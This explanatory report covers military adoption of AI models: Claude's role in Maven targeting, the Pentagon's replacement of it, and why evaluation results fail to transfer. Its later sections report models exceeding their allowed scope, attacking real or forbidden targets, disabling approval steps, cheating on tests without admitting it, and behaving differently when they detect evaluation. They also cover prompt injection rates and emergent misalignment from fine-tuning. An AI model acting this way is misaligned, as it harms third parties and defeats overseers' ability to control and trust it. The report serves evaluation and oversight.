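Those are savings of 85% and more than 92%, and it makes sense for the people who know a job to help design the tool. But both figures come from the officer whose team built the agents, and he gave no error rates. The cyber workflow would still take 15 hours if the agent missed a tenth of the problems that soldiers used to find. It is also unclear whether those hours include checking the agent's work.

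Hetrick's team also enlisted the cyber officers to help spread the tool. This shares a good idea efficiently, but other units may have different networks, data and staff, so the first unit's experience may not apply to them.

The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, is easier to check. Recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs or how to process one, and it draws on a curated collection of approved procedures. The Army developed it in less than three months. A recruiter who doubts an answer can look up the rule or ask a senior colleague, and a mistake will usually cause a delay rather than loss of life.

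### Claude in the Iran campaign

Claude's use in the Maven Smart System is the clearest public example of a general-purpose model doing a job that can affect who is killed. Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with Palantir. It also reported that the military had used Claude in its raid against Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

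The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk advocacy group. Press reports broadly support the account. McNamee, of the news site Capital Brief, cites the Washington Post and describes Maven, with Claude embedded in it, as providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation.

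People who spoke to the BBC said analysts used Maven to find and organise satellite imagery, drone footage and other visual data, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reposted by MyJoyOnline. The analysts then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

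Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software. It had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon, and people still had to act on its output, as in the strike cell example.

The figure of 1,000 targets is not a count of strikes, which Kane and Chaudhry put at 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It also doesn't show how much Claude contributed, because Maven contains other software and the public accounts don't separate Claude's contribution from the rest. Claude may have proposed many of the targets, or it may mostly have ranked and written up targets that analysts had already found.

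One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but analysts working in parallel could have spent longer than that on each. With 50 on duty around the clock, the average could have been 72 minutes. Outsiders can't judge the review without knowing how many people took part and how many suggestions they rejected, and neither number is public. The Pentagon wants a faster pace. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want to use Maven for 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

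A US strike on an Iranian school raised the question of whether AI had contributed to a fatal error. Kane and Chaudhry put the deaths at 156, including 120 children. In their view, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. With an investigation under way, a senior defence official declined to discuss whether AI had played any role, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg article. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a better model might not have helped, because it might have ranked the same outdated report just as highly.

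Maven used Claude for different missions, ranging from summarising documents to identifying targets. The public accounts do not show who approved its use for targeting or what tests came first.

### Intelligence work

Much of this work involved intelligence as well as targeting. The BBC's sources described Claude as a critical tool for sorting large quantities of information and mentioned research, analysis and intelligence gathering. MyJoyOnline attributes this work to Pentagon staff and does not mention the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Those agencies' use of general-purpose models on their own missions is much harder to see than the work on GenAI.mil.

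Some US allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so it matters to them which model the Pentagon connects to it. An allied officer who has learned how far to trust one model's summaries may not know that today's summary came from a different one.

### Replacing Claude

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models. The Pentagon therefore had to replace its only language model for classified work while fighting a war.

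People close to the work gave very different estimates of how long replacing Claude would take. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. Pentagon users thought the replacement could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The Marine Corps dropped Claude early. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a colonel who confirmed on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

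The estimates differ partly because the word "replace" covers several tasks. Engineers can send requests to a different model almost immediately if the surrounding software allows it. But the new model first needs security approval for the classified network, and staff who built workflows around Claude have to adjust them. Users also have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Kahn worried that, early on, people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

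On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two security grades for cloud services, Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 6 refers to networks that handle secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

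Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the eight companies as a mix of open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so they do not offer eight interchangeable models. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had permission to operate on the classified networks. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had not told Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

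By 10 September, Michael was telling reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Michael did not explain what the 90% measured. It could be a share of systems, users or requests, and the last 10% could include the hardest work.

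On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reported a spokesperson's confirmation. Several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran. Michael's statement about Maven could still be true if that use was elsewhere. But some of the BBC's sources described Claude as deeply embedded in Maven, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether his statement is true.

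The Pentagon replaced a model that its staff relied on heavily, in much less than the 18 months that some users expected. But Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

### What did the Pentagon test when it changed models?

Bloomberg's article, republished by The Star, gives the most detailed public account of testing for the change. At the start of March, the Pentagon began asking 25 "power users", people who already used its AI tools heavily, to try models from OpenAI, Google and others. The testers came from five military commands around the world and were asked to help determine which models best supported military operations.

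The testers found that models responded differently to the same prompt and that rewording prompts for each model improved the results. A fair comparison therefore has to test each model with prompts written for it. If analysts reused a prompt they had refined for Claude, they might underrate a good replacement or miss a weakness that appeared only after rewording.

The official who described the tests would not share any measurements or provisional rankings. The tests ran on a platform separate from Maven, so they could show which model experienced users liked, but not how it would behave with Maven's data, connections and time pressure.

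A preference vote among 25 people is also weak evidence of small differences. If two models were equally good and each tester chose at random, there would be about a 21% chance of 15 or more preferring a particular one. Testers may also prefer a model because it is fast or writes clearly, which doesn't make its target lists correct. Michael made this kind of comparison himself in September, when he told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both.

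There is no public evidence that anyone repeated Maven's targeting tasks with the new models and compared their errors with Claude's. The Pentagon may have done this in secret, and the official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon might publish a final evaluation. Testers can make that comparison only if someone kept a set of cases with known answers and recorded Claude's results on them.

### Training on classified data

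So far, the models on classified networks have mostly processed secret documents without being trained on them. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon wanted to let companies such as OpenAI or xAI train military versions of their models on classified material. This material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

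Under the plan, a copy of the model would be trained on classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed. It isn't clear whether training on classified data has begun.

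The safeguards in the plan mainly protect secrets from the company's staff, but secrets could also reach the model's users. When a system retrieves documents, software can check a user's clearance before adding a report to the prompt. Once a model has been trained on a report, the contents may be spread through its weights, and there is no separate document to withhold. A user with a lower clearance could ask an ordinary question and receive a detail from a top secret report without the user or a supervisor realising.

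Telling the model to keep secrets would be a weak defence, because it might not always follow the instruction. It would be safer to give each trained model or adapter only to people cleared for everything in its training data. That would limit how widely the Pentagon could share each version and give testers more versions to check.

Keeping secrets out of the training data does not completely remove the problem. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness data and deployment information, and someone asks it which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer could expose a military weakness that none of the documents describes. The depot's harmless maintenance summaries could become sensitive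 in the same way once somebody connects them to other records.

### The case for flexibility and what is still missing

Michael's first argument for using several models is that depending on one is dangerous. He told reporters in September that relying solely on Claude had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because troops would have been stuck with it if it had fallen behind its competitors. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders saw how dependent they were on one software provider.

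Kahn, who is no longer in government, also called the May agreements a necessary step. She argued that people who can compare several models learn more quickly that the models differ in accuracy and speed. She added that users need training to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

The argument about dependence is strong, and the difficulty of removing Claude supports it. But that difficulty also shows that having other suppliers under contract does not guarantee a quick replacement. OpenAI and Google already had capable models in February, and the change still took seven months. A second model is useful in an emergency only if it is already approved to run on the network and has performed acceptably on the tasks it might take over.

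The other main argument is the need to move faster than an opponent. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the aim is to "deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt". Stanley likewise rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". On this view, waiting for a better-tested system is also risky, because the opponent may act first and overworked staff make mistakes too. Marcuse argues more mildly that service members should have the same quality of software at work as at home.

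The Iran campaign gives this argument some support. Claude was already on the classified network when the war began, so Central Command did not have to order a new system and wait for it. Kane and Chaudhry report that operations moved at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is evidence of speed, but it does not show how much of the increase was due to Claude or how many of the targets were correct.

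The Pentagon has been slower than its announcements suggest. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. Without the demonstrations, outsiders can't tell whether the problem is the technology, bureaucracy or overambitious dates.

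Users also lack tools that are common outside government. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no access to an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model so that people don't have to copy text into a chat window. The official could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox, and estimated getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems.

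That is one anonymous official's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim of 100,000 agents. The official may have meant agents that can act in other software, while the platform's count may include much simpler tools. In practice, many users can change a model's instructions in minutes but still can't connect it to the systems they work in.

Computing power is another constraint. Harper quotes Stanley as saying "We don't have the capacity", and Stanley thought the shortage affected the whole industry. He wanted the Pentagon to choose models more deliberately, matching their size and scope to each job, partly to reduce the cost of running them.

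## Why do earlier test results not carry over to a new mission?

The hypothetical depot's staff found that their model left an important detail out of about 2 summaries in every 100. That rate applies to this version of the model, with these instructions and tools, summarizing mechanics' reports like those in the test, and it depends on which details the depot's staff consider important. If any of these conditions changes, the rate may no longer hold, and the strike cell changed nearly all of them.

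### The conditions behind a result

| Change | Condition that no longer holds | What the depot's 2% figure still shows |
|---|---|---|
| The strike cell writes instructions for ranking targets | Instructions, and the meaning of an error | Nothing direct about wrong rankings |
| The strike cell connects a store of intelligence reports | Inputs and tools | How well the model condenses mechanics' reports, which the strike cell doesn't need |
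| The depot lets the model order parts | Tools | How often a summary omits a detail, but not how often the wrong part arrives |
| The supplier updates the model | Version | A baseline for repeating the test |
| Engineers fine-tune the model on past target rankings | Version, because the weights have changed | How good the summaries were before the training |

The strike cell kept the model's weights, but new instructions alone may change a model's behaviour considerably, so its officers could be wrong to regard them as a minor change. OpenAI tested the effect of instructions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with its new flagship model in September. Models worked in email, sales and project management software, on tasks designed to make mistakes easy, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an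 earlier model, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it.

A unit that replaces one page of instructions with another could unknowingly delete a safeguard like this policy, and tests run with the old page would not reveal the loss. Newer models may depend less on such a policy. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it.

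Test results also depend on the test's settings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, often before their release. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent can use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes the measured capability, so a model that failed a task in testing may succeed when a user allows it more computing. Testers can also get the settings wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark three weeks after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

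### Different inputs, different error rates

An overall error rate is an average across different kinds of input. If each kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the inputs, and the model fails on that kind at a rate eᵢ, then the overall error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Suppose 90% of the depot's reports are routine and the model fails on 1% of them. The other 10% describe unusual faults, and it fails on 11% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The depot then sends the model to a base that repairs battle damage, where 80% of reports are unusual. The overall failure rate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%, although the model's failure rate on each kind of report hasn't changed.

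Researchers call a change in the mix of inputs "distribution shift." If the depot's staff had recorded the model's errors by kind of report, they could have predicted the 9% without running a new test. They couldn't have done the same for the strike cell, because they never tested the model on intelligence reports, including ones planted by an enemy, so the formula would contain error rates that nobody has measured.

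A model's test results can differ greatly between tasks. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found this for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce content that their sources don't support. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with documents that the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the material that the model learned from.

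To test how well models answer from memory, the team had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, which most developers include in their training data. The team generated new questions for each evaluation so that models could not have memorised the test. It also asked models for longer answers and for information about things that don't exist. For summaries, it reported results from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

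| Task | What counts as an error | GPT-4o's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | The summary is inconsistent with the article | 1.5% |
| Describe an invented business, event or product | The model treats it as real | 19% |
| Write a long answer from memory | A claim has no support in Wikipedia | 29% |
| Answer a short question from memory | The answer is wrong, counting only questions the model attempted | 45% |
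| Describe an invented species or medicine | The model treats it as real | 66% |

The rows count different things, so they don't show that GPT-4o is 30 times worse at questions than at summaries. But a buyer who saw only the 1.5% figure would have had no warning of the other results. The last figure in the table is more than three times the one for invented businesses, even though the two tasks are almost the same.

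A model that scores well on one task is not always the better choice for another. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model made errors in 3.9% of summaries, more than GPT-4o. On short questions, only 27% of the answers it gave were wrong, but it declined to answer 57% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. The right choice depends on whether a wrong answer or no answer does more harm, which may well differ between the depot and the strike cell.

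The strike cell's model works from documents, so the memory tests don't match its job exactly. FaithEval, which Bang and colleagues also review, is closer. It gives models documents that contradict each other, contradict common knowledge or don't contain the answer. Models often answered from common knowledge instead of the documents, and they gave confident answers when the documents contained none. A targeting officer needs the model to follow a report that a well-known barracks has become a field hospital, even though the report contradicts what the model learned in training.

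All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer errors. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. Researchers still use the HalluLens tasks, for example in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), but the percentages in the table are out of date. There is less reason to think the gaps between tasks have closed. A summary is easier because the answer is in the prompt, however good the model is.

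### Training for one task can damage another

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for its other abilities. If the new examples don't include an old task, training won't correct changes that make the model worse at it. Researchers call this loss "forgetting."

Bang and colleagues cite two earlier findings about how further training can harm a model. Training a model to produce answers that people prefer can make it lose some of its varied abilities, which researchers call the alignment tax. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can encourage it to hallucinate. In a project such as EdgeRunner's, which aimed to add military knowledge, the training may improve the model's answers about infantry tactics while making it more likely to invent an answer about something else.

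How much training for a new mission damages performance on the old one depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change the weights much more than an adapter does, though the size of the change is only a rough guide to the damage, because a small change to an important weight can matter more than a large change elsewhere. The more practical advantage of an adapter is that the server can apply the strike cell's adapter only to the strike cell's requests, so the depot's summaries come from the same weights as before and the old test still applies to them. If both missions used one fully fine-tuned model, the depot would have to test its summaries again.

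Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing examples of old tasks into the new training set, so that changes that harm those tasks also raise the training error. But this protects only the tasks the developers include. A general-purpose model can do far more than any training set covers, so a unit may not discover that the model has lost an ability until the next time the unit needs it.

Forgetting is the easiest of these problems to detect. The old test questions and the old results already exist, and staff can rerun them.

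### Weaker refusals and wider misbehaviour

Commercial models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can change the weights those refusals depend on. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, widely used training data could weaken a model's safeguards, though less than data chosen to do harm. Customers could therefore weaken the safeguards without intending to.

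The depot would be unlikely to notice. If it fine-tuned its model on several thousand good summaries, a test of the new summaries might show fewer omissions, but nobody would think to check whether a maintenance tool still refused to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the strike cell or anyone else later took over the tuned model, the supplier's published safety results would no longer apply to it.

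That research tested models from 2023, which are now several generations old, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is today. AISI has newer evidence on a different safeguard. In October 2026, it assessed open-weight protein models used in biology research, whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. AISI found this filtering effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The worry is that fine-tuning could supply the missing knowledge, whereas a chatbot already has the knowledge and fine-tuning can weaken its refusal to share it. In both cases, a safety result for the original model is weak evidence about a fine-tuned one.

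In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models that already had safety training on answers containing computer code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that research, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

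The team compared these models with others trained on harmless data. Training on secure code did not cause the wider misbehaviour, so training on code was not enough by itself. Training on insecure code did not cause it either when the examples presented the code as educational. The second comparison is more informative, because the code still had security holes and only the apparent reason for writing it was different. It suggests that the misbehaving models learned something about how an assistant treats its users, as well as a way of writing code.

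The spread of harmful behaviour beyond the trained task has at least two possible explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment, which would mean that it partly undoes earlier safety training. Another possibility is that fine-tuning might strengthen a general pattern of harmful behaviour that the model learned from its original training text, because that pattern fits the bad examples well. Both could be true, and either way, checking only the trained task would miss the problem.

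No public experiment shows the same effect in a targeting model, and a flaw in the training data will not necessarily spread. But the strike cell might train its model on past rankings in which officers, short of time, left out doubts about civilians nearby. The depot's staff would know to look for missing doubts in the new rankings, but they would have less reason to check whether the model's answers on other subjects had also become less candid.

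Military users are most likely to run into these fine-tuning problems with small and medium-sized open-weight models, which they can train themselves. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model in the research is not much bigger than EdgeRunner's, so the research is more relevant to such projects than its age suggests. It is less relevant to the newest commercial models on GenAI.mil, which staff mostly adapt with instructions and documents.

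### Agents fail in ways that questions don't reveal

A question-and-answer test checks only the model's written answers. An agent also takes actions, so it can fail in ways the test doesn't cover.

A model that scores 99% on single questions can still make a much less reliable agent, because errors can accumulate over many calls to the model. EdgeRunner averages 15 calls for a research task. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 14% of tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁵) would include at least one. The actual rate may differ, because real errors are not independent and an agent may notice and correct a mistake.

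An agent may also do something nobody asked for. In July 2026, during a routine evaluation, AISI ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. AISI reports that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Staff counted 19 such actions and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

The instructions may have contributed to the failure. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them explicitly what else they could or could not do with it. Human contractors would probably have understood the limit without being told. A test made up only of written questions could not have revealed this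 failure, because the model would have had no internet connection to misuse.

Agents can also score well by cheating, which AISI defines as reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. If the strike cell tests its tool on old cases while the document store still holds the officers' final target lists, an agent could find the lists and copy them. It would get an excellent score, but the score would not measure how well it handles new targets.

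In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or report, hoping a model will follow them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's system card, the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but 8.5% would be a serious weakness in a tool that reads reports an enemy may have planted. The depot's test could not have measured this weakness because none of the mechanics there were trying to deceive the model.

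A failure that looks minor in one setting can have consequences in a new mission. In an OpenAI simulation based on real coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing software checks. Astra did so but gave the helper every available permission and turned off the step that required approval for each action. A parts-ordering agent at a depot could be set up with the same excess permissions and no approval step, and it would still pass a test that checked only whether the right parts arrived.

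### A new version on the same test

When a supplier updates a model but the mission stays the same, staff can rerun the old test. The results will probably change, and not always in the direction the supplier advertises.

Bang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 on short questions. Out of every 100 questions, Llama 3.1 declined 52, answered 30 correctly and got 18 wrong, while Llama 3.3 declined 20, answered 40 correctly and got 40 wrong. A buyer who looked only at correct answers would see an improvement of a third, but would miss that wrong answers had more than doubled, which would affect a unit that had come to rely on the older model's refusals.

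Switching to a larger or newer model can change behaviour just as much. AISI ran OpenAI's models through simulations of difficult cyber security tests, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. All the targets were simulated, so no real systems were at risk. But a customer who had tested GPT-5.5 this way and found no attacks would have been wrong to assume the same of Astra.

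OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both results may be right. The forbidden target in OpenAI's test was part of the equipment around the problem, while in AISI's simulation the model had internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI also trains its models not to cheat, and it built its test to see whether that training applied in an unfamiliar case. The system card cautions that the zero result does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. A claim that a model "stays within scope" therefore needs to include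 the conditions it was tested under, as does the depot's 2% figure.

In AISI's test, Astra's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. According to the system card, Astra carried out the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). It isn't clear why the 12% is so much lower than the 29.2% that AISI reported later in the month.

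This is encouraging for users, because clear instructions take little effort to write. But the remaining failures occurred after a plain prohibition. Astra also often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A unit that sets up automatic replies to keep an agent working could create the same situation.

A model may also behave differently because it has detected the test. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that AISI's environment might be a simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result is weaker evidence about real missions. Equally, a model may behave well because it expects to be graded. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's output showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples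 at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

Evidence that a model cannot do something can also become outdated. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to defeat. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical run cost $168, down from $429, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

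The test does not show that these models can break into any well-defended organisation. Its network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The same advice would apply to the owners of a military network who had approved an agent partly because an earlier version could not do much damage.

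### What does carry over

Earlier test results still have some value. Many adaptations leave a model's general behaviour intact, as the secure-code comparison in Betley and colleagues' research illustrates. Performance on one task can also predict performance on a similar one.

The two HalluLens tasks about invented things allow a rough measurement. Bang and colleagues compared how the 13 models ranked on each, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models, counts the pairs that both tasks put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders and divides by the total. Thirteen models make 78 pairs. The tasks agreed on 62 and disagreed on 16, so

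tau = (62 − 16) / 78 ≈ 0.59

where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Someone who used one task to choose between two of the models would have made the right choice for the other task about 79% of the time. That is useful for drawing up a shortlist. It doesn't help with estimating an error rate, because GPT-4o's rate was 19% on one task and 66% on the other.

Some tests are better than others at predicting how a model will perform on different tasks. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' uses of AI, have predicted gains on its other unpublished tests much better than older versions of HealthBench did, but it doesn't give the figures. A test built around professional work could plausibly predict performance on other professional work, but military users would need to confirm this for their own tasks.

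Earlier test results are most useful when the test closely resembles the job. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete it with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 of Astra's attempts, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test.

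Because the tasks came from real work, the results are better evidence about coding at OpenAI than the hacking problems are. OpenAI warns that they are weaker evidence of how Astra will behave for outside customers, who use it for different things. Astra also set off more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials, even though its average result improved. The overall improvement could have misled a military user for whom those searches were the main danger.

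For the same version of a model, bad results may carry over better than good ones. Ranking targets depends on reading reports accurately, so if the depot had found that the model regularly misread plain technical prose, the strike cell would have had a good reason to reject it without further testing. The depot's good result shows that the model has one of the abilities the job requires, but not whether it can weigh an old report against a newer one, follow a document that contradicts common knowledge, or ignore instructions that an enemy has planted.

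## Why does checking take longer than adapting?

The strike cell's officers can't infer their tool's error rate from the depot's results, so somebody has to measure it. The officers adapted the tool in a day on their own, but measuring how often its rankings are wrong takes time from specialists who supply the right answers, officers who try the tool under pressure, security reviewers and lawyers. Adapting the tool faster doesn't shorten that work.

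Published figures cover the administrative steps much better than the testing. The time needed to build a test set or measure human performance depends on the mission, so neither step has a standard duration. The estimates below for those two steps are illustrations.

### From a defined mission to a legal review

Testers first need to know what counts as a failure and how many failures the mission can tolerate. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full Air Force study, warns against requirements that are too broad or too restrictive. Almost any model could meet an overly broad requirement, while an overly restrictive one could lead the Air Force to discard a system that did better than expected overall. The strike cell, for example, would have to decide whether ranking a target fifth instead of third is an error.

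The number of decisions also affects how much error a commander can accept. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that computer vision raised the pace of targeting with Maven from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. At 5,000 a day, a 1% failure rate means 50 failures daily and a 0.1% rate means five. One mission may need separate limits for different kinds of failure, because 50 misidentified buildings could be a catastrophe, while 50 badly formatted entries would be a nuisance.

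The testers then need security clearances. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a new engineer waits "the better part of a year" for one before starting meaningful work. If the tests need a new Pentagon-owned computing site, accrediting it takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. In MeriTalk's trade-press survey, *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI*, 37% of the department's IT leaders named validating models in classified environments as a technical obstacle.

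Accessible data may still be unusable. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme, who said in 2024 that the Army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Pentagon sometimes lacks the rights to data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers did not include those rights.

Building the test set means finding past cases and agreeing on the right answers. Suppose the strike cell collects 300 cases, and three targeting specialists independently rank the targets in each case, taking 20 minutes per case. Each specialist needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, before they start to discuss their disagreements. The test also needs rare and dangerous cases, such as a barracks that has become a field hospital, and these are harder to find than ordinary ones. Civilian developers can collect far more data. Waymo, the driverless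 taxi company, has a dataset of over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and Steckler points out that nothing similar exists for autonomous systems sent to unfamiliar battlefields.

A score of 90% means little until testers know how well people do the same job. Different officers therefore have to work through the cases without the tool, which adds 100 hours per officer. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps made this kind of comparison for Maven. In the most recent public results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures concern objects in images and predate the Iran campaign, so they don't show how well Claude ranked targets. A less accurate tool can still be useful if it is much faster and people check its output.

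Small differences take far more testing to detect than large ones. Detecting a difference between scores of 60% and 84% would take about 50 images each for Maven and the analysts, while detecting one between 82% and 84% would take about 5,500 each. These figures come from a standard calculation that assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Testing with operators comes next, and it can overturn good laboratory results. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security describes an AI pilot, built for a Pentagon research agency, that easily beat a human in simulated dogfights. When engineers put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board to take over if necessary, pilots switched it off because of the same manoeuvres that had impressed the engineers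 in simulation.

Operators also need to work at the speed of the mission during a test. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, though the Israeli military disputes aspects of the reporting. If testers gave officers 20 minutes per case, they would learn little about how a 20-second review works. But a realistic exercise is slow to run. A crew that completes 15 cases a day needs 20 days for 300, and it can't do its normal job during that time.

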